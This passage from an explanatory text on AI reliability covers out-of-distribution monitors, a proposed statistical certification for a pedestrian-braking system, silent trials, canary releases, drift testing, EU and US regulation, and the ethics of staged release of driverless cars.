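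Some invented numbers show how much depends on the monitor. Let q be the share of cases outside the named conditions, r the failure rate there, and d the share of those cases that the monitor catches. If every caught case ends safely,

overall failure rate = (1 − q)p + q(1 − d)r

Suppose 1 percent of cases fall outside a system's conditions, and the system fails once in five of those cases and once in 10,000 of the rest. Without a monitor, a million cases produce about 2,100 failures, about 2,000 of them outside the conditions. A monitor that catches 95 percent of the outside cases cuts the total to about 200, about half of them from outside cases it missed.

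The developer also has to measure d, and can do so only for unusual conditions that someone thought to collect. False alarms cause problems too. The rule that rejected poor photographs in the Thai eye clinics was a monitor of this kind, and it sent patients to specialists they may not have needed. A monitor that rejected every input would prevent every failure but make the system useless. In a car, the fallback can also be dangerous, since stopping suddenly on a freeway may cause a crash.

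### A certification proposal from 2026

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes turning a conditional guarantee into a certificate that a system must obtain before release. Its example is a camera system that brakes a car when it detects a pedestrian.

1. A public authority sets the highest acceptable failure probability and the range of input variation that the system must tolerate. For the braking system, the limit is one failure in a billion hours, borrowed from aviation, and the variations are glare, a scratched lens and sensor noise.
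2. The regulator divides the limit among these variations like a budget. Each variation's failure probability, multiplied by how often the variation occurs, counts towards the total.
3. The developer draws random images of pedestrians and keeps those that the network classifies correctly.
4. For each image, the developer makes many randomly altered copies and records the highest confidence that the network gives to any wrong answer.
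5. A statistical test checks whether these confidence values follow a bell curve, if necessary after a mathematical transformation. The curve then gives the probability that a random alteration will cause a mistake.
6. The developer averages these probabilities over all the images and uses Hoeffding's inequality to add a margin for sampling error. The system passes only if the result is within the limit.
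7. In use, a monitor watches for conditions outside the certified range and triggers a fallback, such as a safe stop. If the developer materially changes the system, or its domain changes, it has to be certified again.

The calculation needs no access to the network's internals, so an outside body could repeat it. A second test against the same public limit could also prove a certificate wrong, whereas documents about how the developer manages risk are harder to disprove. Levy and Perl compare the limit to a speed limit, which reflects how much risk a society accepts and which engineers cannot derive. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, suggest borrowing an existing rule, such as requiring that a new system be at least as safe overall as human performance. That works for driving, which has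 a long accident record, but many other tasks have no such record.

The proposal is much less convincing for a limit of one in a billion. The developer would need about 2.3 billion billion images to make Hoeffding's margin alone that small at 99 percent confidence, and processing them at a million a second would take about 73,000 years. A margin of one percentage point takes only about 23,000 images, so the method is practical for much looser limits.

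The bell curve in step 5 does not solve this. A one-in-a-billion event lies six standard deviations from the average, and a thousand altered copies will rarely include one more than four away. The estimate therefore depends on the curve keeping its shape where there is no data. Levy and Perl cite a test on small networks in which the method came within 1 percent of the exact answer, and another on text with typing errors in which it was off by 0.17 percentage points. Those are good results for ordinary error rates, but 0.17 percentage points is 1.7 million times the limit for the braking system.

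Step 3 also leaves out the pedestrians the network misses in the original images. The certificate covers how often glare or noise turns a correct answer into a wrong one, so the developer has to measure ordinary mistakes separately. Someone also has to convert failures per image into failures per hour. A camera that takes 30 images a second takes 108,000 an hour, but one misread image may not affect the braking.

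Levy and Perl exclude unfamiliar inputs, drift, fairness, explanations and deliberate attacks from the guarantee, and accept that random sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness. They present the braking system as a proof of concept and report no measured failure rate for it. Step 1 may be the most useful part of the proposal, because it requires an authority to publish a number before anyone tests the system.

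### Gathering evidence at limited risk

A certificate covers only the conditions someone named in advance. To learn how the system behaves in other conditions, developers have to observe it in real use, and they can limit the harm while doing so.

In a silent trial, the system runs on live cases, but the people making decisions do not see its output. This tests the system on one site's real patients, equipment and record-keeping, and on any drift that occurs during the trial. The alerts cannot change anyone's treatment, so they do not distort the measurement of accuracy. The silent evaluation of Epic's new sepsis model at three Massachusetts hospitals found 24 false alerts for each correct one in an hour-by-hour analysis. If each alert took three minutes to check, staff would spend 75 minutes checking alerts for every correct one. A hospital can use such a result to change the alert threshold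 or reject the model before staff start receiving alerts.

The trial could not show whether nurses would act on the alerts or whether patients would do better if they did. A pilot, in which a few sites use the output, can show whether staff act on it and reveal practical obstacles like those in the Thai clinics. But pilot sites may have keener staff or better equipment than later sites, and a few sites produce too few cases to reveal rare failures.

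Companies with many users can instead use a canary release, which sends a small share of traffic to the new version. Suppose a chatbot service handles 100 million conversations a day and gives the new model 1 percent of them. If a type of bad reply has doubled from one in 10,000 conversations to two, the company will see about 200 in a day instead of 100, far more than chance would explain. The conversations are real, so the model has no artificial test to recognise. Deployment simulation can give a forecast before this stage, but a canary release lets the company observe how real users react.

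A small release gives staff more time to respond to the rarest failures, but it takes just as many conversations to find one. If a system handles 100 million conversations a day at full release, a failure that occurs once in 10 million will appear about ten times a day, compared with once every ten days at 1 percent of traffic. If staff need two days to confirm the failure and withdraw the model, about 20 more will occur at full release, but probably none at 1 percent.

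A small release can also miss harms that take years to appear, such as loan defaults, and effects that depend on scale. For example, a side street that can carry 1 percent of drivers might jam if the system sent all of them down it.

To measure the effect of acting on the system's output, the developer needs a randomised comparison, such as the trials across hospital wards described earlier. The result applies only to the version of the system, the places and the period in the trial.

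### Testing live shifts as they occur

After full release, the developer still has to notice drift, often before the true outcomes are known. Leest and colleagues propose testing the model on each shift in the data as it appears. For a music service, mistaking a recording fault for a change in customers' behaviour, or the reverse, made their estimates of the model's performance wrong. When both happened at once, the average error in the estimated F1 score was 0.06 if they assumed no change, 0.11 if they reweighted the old data, and 0.36 if they assumed a recording fault.

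Their remedy is to use records of how the data were processed to find out what broke. If the records show that activity counts are missing for half of today's customers, for example, the developer takes older customers whose outcomes are known and reweights them to resemble today's customers. The developer then deletes the activity counts of half of them and scores the model on the result to estimate its current performance. Scoring it again with the counts restored estimates how much a repair would help. In experiments with simulated faults, treating the change in customers separately from the data fault generally improved both estimates. The method can only reproduce faults that the records reveal, and old outcomes can't show that customers with the same habits have become more likely to leave.

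Repeated checks make a false alarm more likely. If a company tests for a rise in failures every day and accepts a 5 percent chance of a false alarm each time, it has a 64 percent chance of at least one false alarm in 20 days even if nothing has changed. Accepting a 0.25 percent chance each day keeps the 20-day chance near 5 percent, but real problems then take longer to detect.

People also have to agree beforehand on what counts as a failure. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, recall the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts used to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that the tool's false positive rates differed by race and that it appeared to discriminate against Black defendants. The developer replied that the scores were calibrated across groups. The two sides had chosen different definitions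 of fairness, and more monitoring would not have settled which one the courts should use.

The company that runs a system usually has the best data on its failures, but it also has an interest in making them look less serious. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) describe a review in which outsiders interview everyone from managers to users and examine both the results and the process that produced them. They tried it on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing help, and found problems specific to each. They do not claim to have shown that a better process causes better results.

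### How the law divides the burden

Regulators can demand evidence before release, after it, or both.

| | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems in the EU, once the rules apply | The provider shows that the system meets requirements that include accuracy and robustness | The provider follows a monitoring plan and reports serious incidents |
| AI medical devices that need US authorisation | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the device and any plan for future changes | The manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new application |
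| Driverless cars in California | The company obtains a state permit | The company reports crashes, and the state can restrict or suspend driving |

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest demands on systems it classes as high-risk. A system can be high-risk because of its use, such as hiring or law enforcement, or because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device. Article 15 requires accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but Levy and Perl point out that it does not specify what form the evidence must take.

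Most of these rules were due to apply from August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted that July, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for systems classed by use and August 2, 2028 for those in regulated products, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards, on quality management. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real", a way for the EU to gain time. Even supporters of the demands could agree that the delay will achieve little unless someone uses it to write standards that developers can measure their systems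 against.

Systems already on the market get a further exemption. If a company has lawfully sold one unit before the new date, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. This spares companies from recertifying old products, but a company can keep the exemption for a model that drift has made less accurate and may lose it by redesigning the model to fix the problem.

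The amended Act makes it easier to gather evidence from real use. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act regulates tests in real-world conditions but not ordinary testing before a product goes on the market. Providers could already run real-world tests on systems classed as high-risk because of their use, and the amendment extends this to regulated products such as medical devices. For another group of products, including cars, member states may now set up their own real-world testing schemes. Participants must normally give informed consent.

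After release, the provider must monitor the system according to a written plan. The European Commission was going to impose a standard template for these plans, but it now has until September 2, 2027 to publish guidance with a voluntary template instead. Providers can therefore design monitoring to suit their products, but regulators may find the results harder to compare.

American law deals more directly with models that change. Since December 2022, the FDA has had explicit power to authorise a predetermined change control plan along with a medical device. Under guidance finalised in December 2024, the plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. A manufacturer could, for example, get permission in advance to retrain a scan classifier on new data, provided that each version passes a specified test. The FDA is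 then approving a procedure for changing the model as well as the model itself, which makes sense for a product that will need regular updates. But a plan covers only changes that the manufacturer foresaw, and someone still has to notice when the device needs changing. In September 2025, the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, including how to detect drift, but this request does not require anyone to monitor them.

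Much of the public evidence on driverless cars comes from reports that regulators require. Lin and colleagues explain why these reports make it hard to compare companies. California's reports of disengagements, in which a test car stops driving itself, left out simulation, private roads and some driving in other states, and companies chose different routes. The state has since expanded its safety reporting. The federal crash reports are useful for spotting incidents, but they can describe the same crash more than once. A large fleet may also report more crashes than a small one even if its cars are safer, and the reports don't include the miles driven, which a regulator needs to calculate a failure rate.

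### Rules that adapt to evidence

In a RAND report, Kalra and Paddock recommended developing the rules for driverless cars alongside the technology and changing them as pilot schemes supply evidence. They thought that even with better test methods, it might be impossible to establish that the cars were safe before the public used them. In that case, a regulator who demanded proof first would never permit them, while one who gave permanent approval on weak evidence would ignore everything learned later.

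A simple version of such a rule could use the human benchmark from Waymo's data, 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. Suppose a regulator licenses a new fleet for 10 million miles, in which human drivers would have about 38 such crashes. The licence ends at the 28th crash, and the fleet may expand if it finishes with 27 or fewer. A fleet no better than human drivers would have less than a 5 percent chance of passing, while one with half as many crashes would have about a 97 percent chance. A fleet with twice the human crash rate would lose its licence after about 3.7 million miles, with about 14 more injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance.

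This rule would miss a slightly higher death rate, which takes far more miles to detect, or a danger confined to one group, such as road workers. California's response to Waymo's freeway closures shows that a regulator can also act on a specific fault before it injures anyone. The EU's postponement differs because it responded to late paperwork, not to new evidence about the systems' safety.

### Experimenting on the public

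Staged release raises a serious ethical problem. If developers learn about a system's failures by releasing it, they are experimenting on people, many of whom never agreed to take part. Unlike the passenger in a driverless taxi, the cyclist beside it and the worker repairing the road did not choose to be involved. In the EU, participants in a real-world test normally have to consent, but the uncertainty remains after the test ends and sales begin. Vadlamani and colleagues add that competition pushes companies to release first and evaluate later, so those deciding how much risk to take may gain from taking more.

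The reply is that delay also causes deaths, and the people who die did not agree to the delay either. If self-driving cars with a death rate 20 percent lower than that of human drivers had driven a tenth of all American miles in 2013, about 650 fewer people would have died that year. RAND's hypothetical fleet of 100 test cars would have needed about 500 years to demonstrate an improvement of that size.

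That reply assumes the cars are safer, which is what the test was supposed to establish. If their death rate were 20 percent higher, the same release would have caused about 650 additional deaths. Starting with a thousandth of the miles would limit the additional deaths to about seven in a year, but it would also limit the lives saved to seven. The case for a small release is therefore strong when other evidence makes a benefit likely, and it weakens quickly when there is less of that evidence. The case also holds only if the release is properly measured, since otherwise nobody will find out whether it is saving lives or causing deaths.

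Nobody can ask every pedestrian in a city for consent. A public authority can decide on their behalf, but it should publish the limits and stopping rules in advance, make the company report its failures, and check whether the risk falls on people who get little of the benefit. The argument that delay causes harm is also much weaker for many other systems than it is for cars. If a bank spends six months running a new credit model alongside the old one without using its output, the bank loses some profit and some applicants wait longer for a fairer decision, but the delay probably kills no one.
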